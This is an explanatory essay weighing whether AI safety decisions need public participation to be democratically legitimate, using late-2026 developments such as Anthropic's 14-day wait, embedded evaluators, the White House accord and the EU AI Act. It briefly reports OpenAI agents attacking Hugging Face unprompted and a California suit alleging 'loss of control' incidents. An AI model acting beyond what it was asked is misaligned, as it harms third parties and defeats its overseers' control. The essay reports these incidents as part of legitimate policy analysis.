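# Does AI safety work need public participation to be democratically legitimate?

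## What democratic legitimacy means and who now decides about AI safety

AI safety work is the research, testing, standard-setting and decision-making meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems. The companies that develop the systems do most of it, and government institutes and outside specialists do much of the rest. The people who would be harmed have little part in it. Whether that matters is a question about democratic legitimacy. Democratic legitimacy is the rightful authority a decision has over people because they had a fair and equal say. The dispute is over whether such a say must include taking part in the decisions themselves.

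On 30 November 2026, news broke that Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, would wait 14 days before letting a new frontier model (one of the most capable) help to build the next one. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to make better AI models, faster and faster. Parekh (2026), writing in *AI* and citing Reuters, notes that 14 days is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require.

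A longer wait gives people more time to find out what a model does before it shapes its successor, but it delays the successor's benefits and revenue. Choosing the length of the wait therefore requires a judgment about how much risk is worth running. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) grants that nobody can bring the risks to zero but holds that the right choices can make them "very small". That leaves open how small is small enough. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds the standard that Anthropic holds up to the industry "woefully inadequate". Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

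Anthropic chose the number itself. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei calls the company's measures "voluntary and unilateral" and presents them as experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic seems entitled to choose the wait, because nobody needs permission to be more careful than the law demands. That argument is less satisfying for the risk that remains on day 15, which falls mostly on people outside the company.

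### Legitimacy, belief, law and trust

Calling a decision democratically legitimate is a normative claim, which surveys cannot settle. Surveys and experiments can measure perceived legitimacy, which is whether people regard a decision or its maker as rightful. Either kind of legitimacy can exist without the other. A popular dictator may be widely seen as rightful without having given anyone a vote, and the losers of a fair election may believe that the winners stole it.

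In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) uses "legitimacy" in the perceived sense and separates it from alignment, the technical aim of getting AI systems to pursue the right objectives safely. Legitimacy concerns who had the right to set those objectives and whether people accept that right. Abiri draws his evidence from social media, where platforms gave far more people the means to speak and organise, but publics still came to question why a handful of firms should rule over online speech. He argues that private AI developers are in the same position because no identifiable political community authorised them. This explains why public acceptance of their authority may be fragile, but leaves open the normative question of whether people would be right to withhold it.

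Legitimacy also differs from legality and from trust. Amodei is proposing a waiting period as new law, so existing law presumably allowed Anthropic's 14 days and would have allowed two. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or industry to deal with AI guardrails. But people can trust experts without accepting that experts have the right to decide, just as they can trust surgeons without thinking that surgeons may decide who pays for surgery.

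### Input, output and throughput

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf, writing about the European Union in *Governing in Europe* (1999), distinguished two grounds on which a government can claim legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from giving the governed a say, so that decisions reflect what they want. Output legitimacy comes from how well decisions solve problems that people share. In 2013 Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which comes from how well officials run the process in between, including whether they work openly, answer for what they do and listen to outsiders.

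AI policy has examples of each. Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw AI beyond human control. If Congress passed it, its defenders could appeal to input, since voters elected the legislators who supported it. The British government appealed to output when it founded its AI Safety Institute with a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI (UK government, *AI Safety Institute*, 2023). One could judge whether the institute had achieved this without knowing who had a say.

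The throughput example is an executive order President Trump signed in June 2026, encouraging developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The framework for reviewing the models remained confidential. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published a coalition letter that thanked the administration for its efforts on AI but urged Trump to release the framework and develop it transparently.

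Scharpf thought that the European Union, where input was weak, had to rely mainly on output. Schmidt argued that throughput cannot compensate in the same way, because a clean process does not make up for people having no say or for bad results, though a corrupt or secretive process can undermine both input and output. If democratic legitimacy comes from a fair and equal say, good results alone cannot supply it either, since a benevolent monarch could produce them too. Those who defend expert bodies by their results usually mean results that voters can inspect and punish officials for, which brings back some input.

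### Consultation, participation and Arnstein's ladder

The word "input" is used loosely in AI policy. After the June order, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said that safety frameworks should develop through democratic institutions, "informed by technical expertise and broad stakeholder input", as Fortune (2026) reported. Drawing on technical expertise is expert consultation, which means asking specialists for advice before others make a decision. "Broad stakeholder input" could mean a meeting with trade associations. It could also mean public consultation, in which an authority invites anyone to comment on a proposal without promising that the comments will change it, or public participation, in which members of the public take part in setting the questions or options, or in making the decision.

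Sherry Arnstein had advised the US government on citizen participation in urban programmes. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), she ranked types of participation on eight rungs, according to how much power citizens get.

| Arnstein's grouping | Rungs, from the bottom up | What citizens can do |
|---|---|---|
| Non-participation | Manipulation; therapy | Nothing: officials set out to educate or "cure" them |
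| Tokenism | Informing; consultation; placation | Learn of plans, comment on them, or advise, while officials keep the decision |
| Citizen power | Partnership; delegated power; citizen control | Bargain with officials, hold most of the votes, or run the programme |

Public consultation is the fourth rung of Arnstein's ladder. Expert consultation has no rung, because Arnstein was ranking the power of citizens. Public participation is harder to place because its rung depends on who makes the decisions. A panel of citizens that advises a developer on which risks to test for is at placation if the developer keeps every decision, and reaches partnership only if the developer agrees to share the decision. Rose suggests that a "People's Constitutional AI Council" might move from public input toward public oversight, which would be a similar move up the ladder.

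Arnstein conceded that a realistic ladder might need 150 rungs, and that neither citizens nor officials are a single bloc. A more important limit for AI is that the ladder measures power, and giving some citizens more power does not always make a decision more legitimate for everyone. If the residents of one city had full control over how much risk a frontier model may carry, they would be on the top rung, but people in the rest of the world would have good reason to object.

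### What "requires" could mean

People who argue over whether legitimacy requires participation may be arguing over three different claims.

If democratic legitimacy requires public participation, then a decision about AI safety made without it lacks that legitimacy, no matter how wise the decision is or who appointed the people who made it. One convincing counterexample would defeat the claim that participation is required. Critics may point to a central bank that sets interest rates under a mandate from an elected parliament. Defenders would then have to show that the bank's decisions also lack democratic legitimacy, or that decisions about AI safety are different.

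On the weaker, contributory reading, participation adds legitimacy, but so do elections, courts and open procedures, and a decision may be legitimate enough without participation. The dispute is then about how much legitimacy participation would add to a given decision, and whether that is worth the delay.

Participation may also be merely instrumental, useful because it brings in information that experts lack or makes people readier to accept the outcome. On this view, a decision made without it is no less legitimate. Of the three claims, this is the only one that surveys and experiments could confirm. Much of Rose's case is instrumental. He describes public anxiety about AI as a commercial risk for companies and a political liability for governments, and he expects engagement to ease it and raise adoption. If an advertising campaign eased it just as well, that argument would favour the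 campaign. Rose also objects that "we are building the future" without the people it is for, which seems to be about more than adoption.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the essay that preceded his November proposals, Amodei (2026) writes that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", which fits any of the readings. He also welcomes the time for public deliberation that slower development would bring. The same essay has a step called "Democratic Coordination", in which AI companies *within democratic countries* agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes that difficult. "Democratic" there describes the countries in which the companies operate, not how anyone reaches the decision.

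### The decisions that AI safety work contains

"AI safety decisions" is a broad label. It covers at least these:

- Which risks to look for. A developer can test whether a model helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons and leave aside economic disruption, which Amodei also counts among the serious risks.
- How to test, and what counts as evidence. In November 2026 Anthropic researchers argued that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves in real use, according to Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.
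- Where to put a risk threshold, the level of danger at which a developer or regulator commits to restrict, delay or stop a system.
- Whether to train, use, release, delay or pause a particular model. Anthropic has put off pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks.
- Who gets access. Anthropic limited its Mythos model to a small group of partners such as big technology companies and banks, and by early June had added another 150 organisations, Fortune reported.
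- Who checks the developer, and how much of what they find the public may read.
- How fast the whole field should move.

### Who makes them in late 2026

Developers make most of these decisions, under safety frameworks they write themselves. Kumari reports that companies still do much of the testing themselves, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each run their own evaluations before and after release.

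The value of self-written rules depends partly on how easily their authors can change them. In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework that requires stronger safeguards as models become more dangerous. The company promised to define the fourth of its safety levels by the time a model reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude 4 Opus with third-level protections, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had not kept that promise. Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was outdated, that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels work, and that its current policy did define capability thresholds for level four. The original commitment had also included detailed "warning sign evaluations". The revision may have been sensible engineering, but Anthropic was free to rewrite its own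 commitment.

Governments have a smaller role. Britain's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, tests frontier models and publishes research. Ministers set it up as a research body, not a regulator, so it can warn a developer but cannot forbid a release. It is accountable to voters indirectly, through ministers who answer to Parliament. In the United States, the June order only encourages developers to share models early.

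In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though nobody had asked them to. In response, Amodei pledged on 12 September that Anthropic would give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess the alignment of models and of the training process. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would adopt the approach too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

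Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything, because some information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators therefore examine the information withheld from the public and report their conclusions.

That makes the evaluators something like the public's delegates, except that Anthropic and OpenAI choose them, rather than the public. Experts told Reuters that this puts the evaluators' independence in doubt, as reported in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. According to the same report, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over publications in early October. Anthropic said that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over full reports. More than 100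 researchers, practitioners and organisation leaders had already signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control, disclose the terms of their access, and take no payment that depends on their findings.

Anthropic gives outside evaluators different terms. Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the company cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Evaluators on Anthropic's lowest tier of access, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio,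 need approval to publish.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". Critics found the scope narrow. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not pre-approved.

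Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can confirm it independently, though Apollo may disclose a refusal. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. That conclusion is hard to dispute on these terms, since an ordinary employee can talk to colleagues without a list.

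Even on METR's better terms, evaluators add mostly throughput legitimacy. They can tell the public whether a company keeps its rules and what dangers they found, and voters and legislators can use that information. Amodei does not list choosing the acceptable level of danger among their tasks. Abiri makes a similar point about Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's content decisions. He argues that such a board can make the use of a company's power less arbitrary without explaining why the company should hold that power.

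The White House Accord on Super Intelligence leaves this division of labour in place. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The companies promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee all of this. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The companies are to meet regularly and settle standards among themselves.

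The accord has some input legitimacy because an elected president signed it. But the principle he endorsed was that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The signatories added that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Public authorities can also act after the fact. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

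In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questioned whether the industry should regulate itself at all, pointing out that Amodei, who proposed slowing the race, ran the company that was winning it. By November Amodei held that self-regulation was not enough, because a single company that refused to go along could endanger the public. Under the law he proposes, regulators could block a model's training, internal use or release, and a qualified agency could extend the 60 to 90 days. The agency would also set capability thresholds that a model could not pass without matching gains in safety. Diario TI notes that he suggests no values for these thresholds, so the decision about how much danger is too much would move from company executives to public officials.

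## The case that elected government and expert advice are enough

Many people who want AI under democratic control see no need for the public to take part in decisions about its safety. Voters elect legislators, legislators give agencies limited powers, and agencies take advice from experts. If an agency set a risk threshold for frontier models this way, the threshold would have the same authority as a legal limit on lead in drinking water, which hardly anyone considers illegitimate just because no citizens' panel approved it.

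*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* makes a similar argument. It shares the aim of making AI democratically legitimate but proposes indirect oversight, because wider participation could be expensive and inefficient and would heavily burden participants.

On this view, authority comes from voters. Voters did not authorise Anthropic to choose a 14-day wait or OpenAI to pick its own assessors, so the view does not support the arrangements of late 2026. The philosopher Annette Zimmermann, in *How to really democratize AI*, complains that technology companies claim to be aligned with democratic values merely because they operate in democracies. Anyone who believes in delegation should agree with her, and should want a statute to govern these decisions, because a company can work inside a democracy without acting under its authority.

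### How authority passes from voters to experts

The political scientist Kaare Strøm, in *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies* (2000), described representative government as a chain. Voters delegate to legislators, legislators to a prime minister and cabinet, and ministers to civil servants. Accountability runs in the opposite direction, since those who hold power answer to whoever granted it and can lose it.

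American limits on air pollution show these links, with a president in place of a prime minister. In the Clean Air Act of 1970, Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit common pollutants at the level "requisite to protect the public health", with an adequate margin of safety. Congress thereby settled a question of value by putting health first, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2001 that the agency may not consider the cost of compliance when it sets a limit. Congress left the number to the agency because it depends on what a pollutant does to people's lungs. A committee of outside scientists advises the agency, which must publish its proposal, take comments from anyone, and explain why if it departs from the committee's advice.

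The committee recommended an ozone limit of 60 to 70 parts per billion. In 2008 the EPA's administrator, Stephen Johnson, whom the president had appointed and the Senate had confirmed, chose 75. Several states and health groups sued. In 2011, a year before he faced re-election, President Obama stopped the EPA from tightening the limit. In 2013 a federal appeals court upheld Johnson's limit for health but sent back a companion standard because the agency had not justified it properly.

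Scientists advised on the ozone limit, public officials decided it, a court examined the reasons, and voters could punish the president. The public could comment but had no share in the decision. Even if Johnson and Obama both chose badly, it is hard to say what authority the limit lacks because the public did not help decide it.

This case rests on a division of labour that the philosopher Thomas Christiano defended in *The Rule of the Many* (1996). Citizens choose the aims of their society, and officials and experts work out the means. Voters can do their part without technical expertise. Someone who has never trained a model can still want models that do not help people make biological weapons, just as someone who knows nothing about lung disease can want clean air.

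There is also a good case that this arrangement treats citizens equally. In a general election every adult citizen has one vote. A panel of 100 people gives its members far more say than anyone else, and an open meeting favours people who have time to attend. Campaign money and uneven constituencies make real elections less equal than the rule of one vote each implies. Still, if democratic legitimacy comes from a fair and equal say, an election followed by delegation may come closer to providing one than many participatory exercises do.

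Elections give governments only rough instructions, though, because one vote every few years has to cover taxes, hospitals, war and AI together. A party can win while most of its supporters dislike its AI policy. Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz offered a partial answer in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984). They argued that legislators do not need to monitor agencies constantly, because they can set up procedures that let citizens and interest groups raise the alarm, and step in when somebody does.

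That works for dangers that hurt some people early and visibly. It works less well when a large disaster may come without a smaller warning first, or when the evidence is in a confidential report. The July attack on Hugging Face was a kind of alarm, but the promise of outside evaluators that followed came from the companies, not from Congress.

### Why this is not rule by experts

Critics may call this arrangement technocracy, which *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes as decision-making led by experts. Most defenders of delegation would reject the label because officials can depart from expert advice. In the ozone case, the experts recommended one number and a public official chose another.

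In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), the political theorist Robert Dahl used "guardianship" for the stronger view, as old as Plato, that a minority with superior knowledge and virtue should govern everyone else. He took it seriously as democracy's great rival, but answered that governing requires moral judgments and trade-offs between competing aims, and that technical training does not make anyone an expert in those. He also distinguished giving up the final say from delegating some decisions to experts, as a patient does who follows a doctor's orders but can still change doctors.

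Epistocracy distributes political power by knowledge or competence. In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan argued that an incompetent electorate wrongs the people it governs, much as an incompetent jury wrongs a defendant. He considered several remedies, including an exam for would-be voters, extra votes for the well informed, and a council of knowledgeable people with a veto over legislation. The delegation view requires none of these, because everyone keeps one vote and the elected government can dismiss the experts. David Estlund, who coined the word "epistocracy", gave the basic objection to it in *Democratic Authority* (2008), which is that knowing better than others does not by itself entitle someone to rule them.

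Delegation therefore differs from guardianship in that someone voters can remove is able to overrule the experts. But a legal power to overrule them can have little effect in practice. Dahl argued in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) that Americans had let something close to guardianship develop around nuclear strategy, even though they elected the president who commanded the weapons and the Congress that paid for them. Few outsiders knew enough to question the strategists.

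The same could happen with frontier AI. A minister who receives a worrying evaluation of an unreleased model has to rely on a few people to interpret it, many of whom work for the developer or depend on the developer for access. An agency with its own technical staff would help, and Britain's AI Security Institute already gives ministers some of that expertise.

### Whether AI needs democratic legitimation at all

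The best-known philosophical case against wider participation is *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022) by Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher at Syracuse University. He opposes the demand that more people be more involved in more decisions about AI, from development to deployment. He argues that this demand answers no real need for legitimation, duplicates existing institutions, uses so many resources that it leads to injustices, is morally short-sighted, and is the wrong response to the injustices that motivate it.

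In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) argue that eight sceptical arguments, which they call "traps", seem plausible but are misconceptions. They allow that democratising AI may well have drawbacks, and conclude only that people should not dismiss it prematurely. Even if they are right about all eight, refuting those arguments does not establish that AI safety decisions require public participation.

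On legitimation, Himmelreich argues that participation takes money and time and may produce worse decisions, so its advocates have to show why AI calls for it. As Maas and Moreno Inglés reconstruct the argument in *Beyond Participatory AI* (2024), three things could justify participation: coercive power, pervasive effects on people's lives, and involvement in systems of cooperation. Himmelreich finds none of them in AI itself. AI is coercive only where institutions such as courts were coercive already, its pervasive effects come from the social structures around it, and it does not create or extend cooperative systems.

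Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that AI coerces people in a wider sense, because medicine, finance and the courts all use it and nobody can live normally in a modern society without being subject to it. This seems to stretch the word too far. People cannot opt out of shipping containers either, and few would say that containers coerce them. Maas and Moreno Inglés also reply, more convincingly, that developers build values into a system when they decide, for example, what counts as "fair", so not all of its effects come from the society around it.

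Himmelreich's paper also came out ten months before ChatGPT, when much of the debate concerned systems that scored loan applications or advised judges. A scoring program may add little to the power that banks already had, but a model that could help a stranger make a biological weapon exposes people to a new danger. They cannot avoid that danger by declining to use the model, so "pervasive impact" looks like a fair description, at least for AI safety.

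Even if decisions about frontier AI need democratic legitimation, an elected legislature could supply it. Defenders of the delegation view can therefore drop the objection that these decisions need no democratic legitimation. They probably should, because if the objection were right, the decisions would not need legitimation from Parliament or Congress either.

### Cost, blind spots and injustice

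Public participation that takes a lot of time and money could become unjust. People who can spend three weekends on AI policy are more likely to have savings, childcare and predictable working hours, and a government cannot use the money it spends on facilitators for anything else.

*The urban right to AI* (2026), which concerns AI in public spaces, replies that cities already pay to consult people about physical infrastructure and should do the same for high-impact AI, spending more where the risk is higher. It recommends paying participants and recruiting from groups that usually go unheard. It also suggests comparing the expense of participation with the damage done by harmful or illegitimate systems, including lost public trust and the expense of repairing the harm. Paying participants addresses much of the inequality in who can attend. The comparison is harder to use because it favours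 participation only where participation would have prevented the harm.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) makes a commercial version of the reply. It argues that, for several critical areas of decision-making, democratic processes would cost a company substantially less than rushing to comply with new regulation, being forced to reorganise under antitrust law, or losing market value after the public loses trust. This may persuade a company on financial grounds, but the first two costs arise only if governments act, so the argument depends on the same elected institutions that the delegation view relies on.

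The objection from cost is strongest against the proposal Himmelreich criticized, which was to involve more people in more decisions. Involving the public in every evaluation of every model would be absurd. The objection is weaker against involving the public in setting a national threshold for how much danger a model may pose. An agency might revise that threshold every year or two, and it would apply to every developer and protect everyone in the country. Even a lavish process would cost little compared with training a frontier model.

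Himmelreich argues that wider participation is morally myopic because it leads the public to overlook some harms and creates moral problems of its own. People tend to notice harms like those they have experienced. A panel drawn from one country might care a lot about job losses at home but little about foreigners or people not yet born, who would also suffer from a catastrophe. The law could require an agency to consider both groups.

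An expert agency could be given a duty to consider foreigners and future people, who cannot vote in the elections that authorise it. But legislators would have to impose that duty, and they answer to the same short-sighted public. Delegating decisions to the agency counters short-sightedness better than public participation only if some distance from voters makes officials look further ahead, and that distance also makes them harder to hold to account.

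Zimmermann addresses a broader complaint, that democracies often decide badly because they are open to misinformation, slow to act and liable to ignore experts. She concedes most of this but answers that corporate boards and technology elites are worse. She thinks people who say democracy has failed are often pointing to newsrooms and activist groups that lack the resources to do their work, and she proposes repairing those institutions. This is a persuasive reply to companies that want to be left alone. It has less force against Himmelreich, who can agree about corporate boards and still prefer a competent public agency to wider participation.

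The two camps disagree less about expertise than their titles suggest. *The urban right to AI* does not propose that residents set technical parameters, and it gives experts an advisory role, especially where the stakes are high. It accepts that organised interests can capture participatory processes too, and proposes independent facilitators, rotating membership and clear rules about who decides. These precautions are sensible, and agencies need similar ones because industry lobbies them as well.

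Himmelreich also argues that participation is the wrong kind of response to injustice. *Beyond Participatory AI* quotes his view that democracy as an idea "is not well-equipped" to respond properly to injustice and oppression. If a hiring system discriminates against disabled applicants, they need a law against it and somewhere to complain, even if the people at a well-run public meeting thought the system was fine.

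Maas and Moreno Inglés agree with Himmelreich that participation should not be the only emphasis, and they want to involve representative groups rather than everyone. They also think that participation by invitation can make matters worse. If a developer can decide whom to invite, which suggestions to use and when to stop listening, the participants have no more power than before, and the developer looks better for having asked them. Maas and Moreno Inglés compare this to living under a benevolent dictator, who treats people well but could stop at any time.

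The paper's solution is "participation teeth". By law, an independent party trained in the task would join the design process, suggest which people to include, and check that developers take them seriously. Developers would have to disclose what participants said and show how they used it, and participants could contest the result. The paper also proposes exploring co-operative and other forms of ownership, because it traces much of developers' power to who owns the computing hardware.

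Maas and Moreno Inglés want to move beyond participatory AI without opposing it, but their first step relies on elected government, because only a legislature could give their proposal legal force. They add to the delegation view a claim about what the statute should contain. Himmelreich's objections do not settle the arguments about political equality that determine whether being left out is a wrong in itself, even under good laws.

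### Making administration more democratic

Himmelreich would democratise AI by improving the democratic quality of the administrative and executive parts of collective decision-making. He says the question is "not so much whether AI should be democratized but how". Maas and Moreno Inglés describe him as favouring a deliberative approach to AI governance.

Under procedures like the EPA's, an agency responsible for frontier AI might have to publish a proposed threshold and its reasons, answer substantial comments, explain any departure from its scientific advisers, and defend the result in court. Legislators could question the agency's head and rewrite its mandate. President Trump's June order, with its confidential review framework, falls well short of that. Some secrecy about dangerous capabilities is reasonable, but a government can usually disclose the standard it applies without revealing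 how to build a weapon.

People could also get better ways to challenge particular decisions. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* suggests that people judged by an AI system could contest its decisions much more directly and efficiently than they can contest those of a government bureaucracy. That seems promising for someone whose benefit claim is refused. It would not help much with catastrophic risk, where people need to object before the harm happens.

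A case from German policing shows why administration matters even where every formal link between voters and officials is sound. Several German states have adopted law-enforcement software from the American company Palantir. Zimmermann points out that its bland local names, such as HessenData in Hesse and VeRA in Bavaria, obscure its origin. Elected state governments are responsible for the software, and voters could in principle remove them. But voters can hardly hold a minister to account for a purchase they have not noticed, and Zimmermann wants them to have a chance to object before such deals are made.

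Himmelreich's alternative can include a good deal of public input, since public comment on a draft rule is a form of public consultation. But Himmelreich rejects the idea that involving more people in more decisions increases legitimacy. According to her publisher, Zimmermann's strategy in *Democratizing AI* (2026) also includes top-down regulation, combined with civic participation, stronger unions for technology workers, and publicly owned open-source AI. Much of the disagreement is about whether top-down regulation would be enough without the other measures.

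### What legislatures have actually decided

The claim that public participation duplicates the work of existing institutions is the easiest of the five to check. If legislatures and agencies are already deciding how much AI risk is acceptable, a new participatory process for the same question may well be redundant.

The European Union has gone furthest. In March 2024 the European Parliament passed the AI Act by 523 votes to 46, and the governments of the member states approved it in May. Some of the value choices are in the text itself, such as a ban on certain kinds of social scoring. Models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations count by default as posing "systemic risk", and their developers must assess and reduce that risk. The European Commission can change the figure, but Parliament or the member states can block the change. Since August 2026 the Commission has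 been able to enforce these duties by fining a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and by requiring it to restrict or withdraw a model. This working chain of delegation counts in Himmelreich's favour.

The computing figure determines which models get extra scrutiny, but it doesn't set how much risk is acceptable. The Act relies heavily for that on a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, which 13 independent experts drafted with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. The code asks each developer to set out and justify its own criteria for deciding whether a systemic risk is acceptable. The decision therefore passes from voters to Parliament, then to the Commission, the experts and finally the developer. The Commission provides a check, because it can find a developer's answer inadequate. But each company still proposes its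 own limit under the code, whereas Congress had a public official choose a single limit for ozone.

Providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants, must reduce risks until they judge what remains "acceptable". A provider that follows the relevant harmonised standards is presumed to have complied. The standards come from CEN and CENELEC, private associations of national standards bodies whose technical committees draw heavily on industry. The Commission requests the standards and decides whether to recognise them. In November 2025 it proposed delaying the high-risk rules, partly because the standards were late, and lawmakers agreed to a delay.

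Unver, in *From technology to democracy recalibrating AI governance*, treats these standards, voluntary codes of conduct and regulatory sandboxes (where companies try out systems under a regulator's supervision) as parts of a technocratic approach that reopens the question of a democratic deficit. The concern is fair because some standards help to define how much discrimination or injury is tolerable. That question is not mostly technical, as accuracy testing can be, and a committee of engineers has no particular authority on it.

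The Act does little to bring other people in. Maas and Moreno Inglés point to two recitals, the explanatory passages before a European law's binding articles. Under one, providers should involve experts and outside stakeholders "when relevant" in choosing how to manage risks. Under the other, those who deploy high-risk systems could involve stakeholders in impact assessments "where appropriate". As they observe, this leaves the decision to the company. The EU has moved somewhat towards openness. In March 2024 its Court of Justice ruled that two campaigning organisations should have free access to toy safety standards, because harmonised standards are part of EU law. Before the ruling, people often had to pay to read such standards.

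American states have legislated too: Illinois through SB 315, and New York through the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a frontier model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after legislators agreed to amendments modelled on a California law. The amended act focuses on disclosure. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

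Both sides can use this episode. Elected politicians argued over whether to impose a limit on risk and chose not to, and voters know whom to blame, which is roughly how delegation should work. But the developers still write the frameworks, so New Yorkers have an AI safety law but no public decision about how much danger they should accept. A participatory process on that question would not seem to duplicate anything.

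Defenders can reply that legislators who leave a decision to developers have also made a choice, and can reverse it. That is true, and in New York the choice was deliberate. The reply is less convincing where the legislature never took up the question. In Britain, Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and the party won a large majority. In September 2026 the government still had no frontier AI bill listed.

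British voters have asked for a limit about as clearly as a general election allows, but they have not yet got one. A government may have good reasons to change its mind, and voters can punish it at the next election. A citizens' panel could not have imposed a limit either, because its recommendations would not bind any developer without a statute.

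## The case that the public must share in the decisions

If Parliament passed a frontier AI bill, defenders of delegation would have most of what they want. Others would still object, because a law can protect the public from dangerous AI without giving them any part in deciding how much risk is acceptable.

### Subjects and objects

A government treats people as objects of governance when it manages or protects them, and as subjects when they make the rules. "Subject" here means the one who acts, as in grammar, not someone who obeys a king. Rousseau gave the classic version of the idea in *The Social Contract* (1762), where he wrote that a people subject to laws ought to be their author.

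Swedish workplaces show the difference between being protected by a safety decision and helping to make it. An employer who puts guards on machines protects the workers without giving them a say. Swedish law also gives workers a part in safety decisions by letting their safety representatives halt work that poses an immediate and serious danger until an inspector rules on it.

The complaint is about decisions that affect people who have no part in making them. Protection itself is not demeaning. Airline passengers want somebody to check the engines, and few want to vote on how. They can also choose not to fly, but nobody can opt out of the risk from a frontier model.

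Technology companies often say that they are "democratising" AI when they make it cheaper or easier to use. *What's Democratic About 'Democratizing AI'?*, by Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues, responds with the example of the Gilbert U-238 Atomic Energy Lab, a 1950s kit that put uranium in the hands of children, to show that wider access is not always good. Owning the kit also gave a child no extra say over nuclear safety. The paper argues that democracy is about making collective decisions in a fair and equal way.

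Defenders of delegation can accept all this and add that voters already make the law through the legislators they choose. An argument for public participation therefore has to show both that people should make the law and that voting does not already let them do so, at least where AI safety is concerned.

### Everyone a decision affects

Roman law contained the maxim that what touches all must be approved by all. It originally applied to guardians who shared responsibility for one ward, and it required the guardians' agreement but not the ward's. Political theorists have since turned it into the affected-interests principle. As Robert Dahl stated it in *After the Revolution?* (1970), everyone affected by a government's decisions has a right to participate in that government.

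Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces its appeal to a basic intuition: "I should want to have a say in decisions that significantly affect my life." Without a say, he writes, people are likely to be at the mercy of forces they can hardly control. Applied to AI safety, the argument is:

1. People should have a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives.
2. Decisions about how much danger a frontier model may pose significantly affect nearly everyone.
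3. Therefore nearly everyone should have a say in those decisions.

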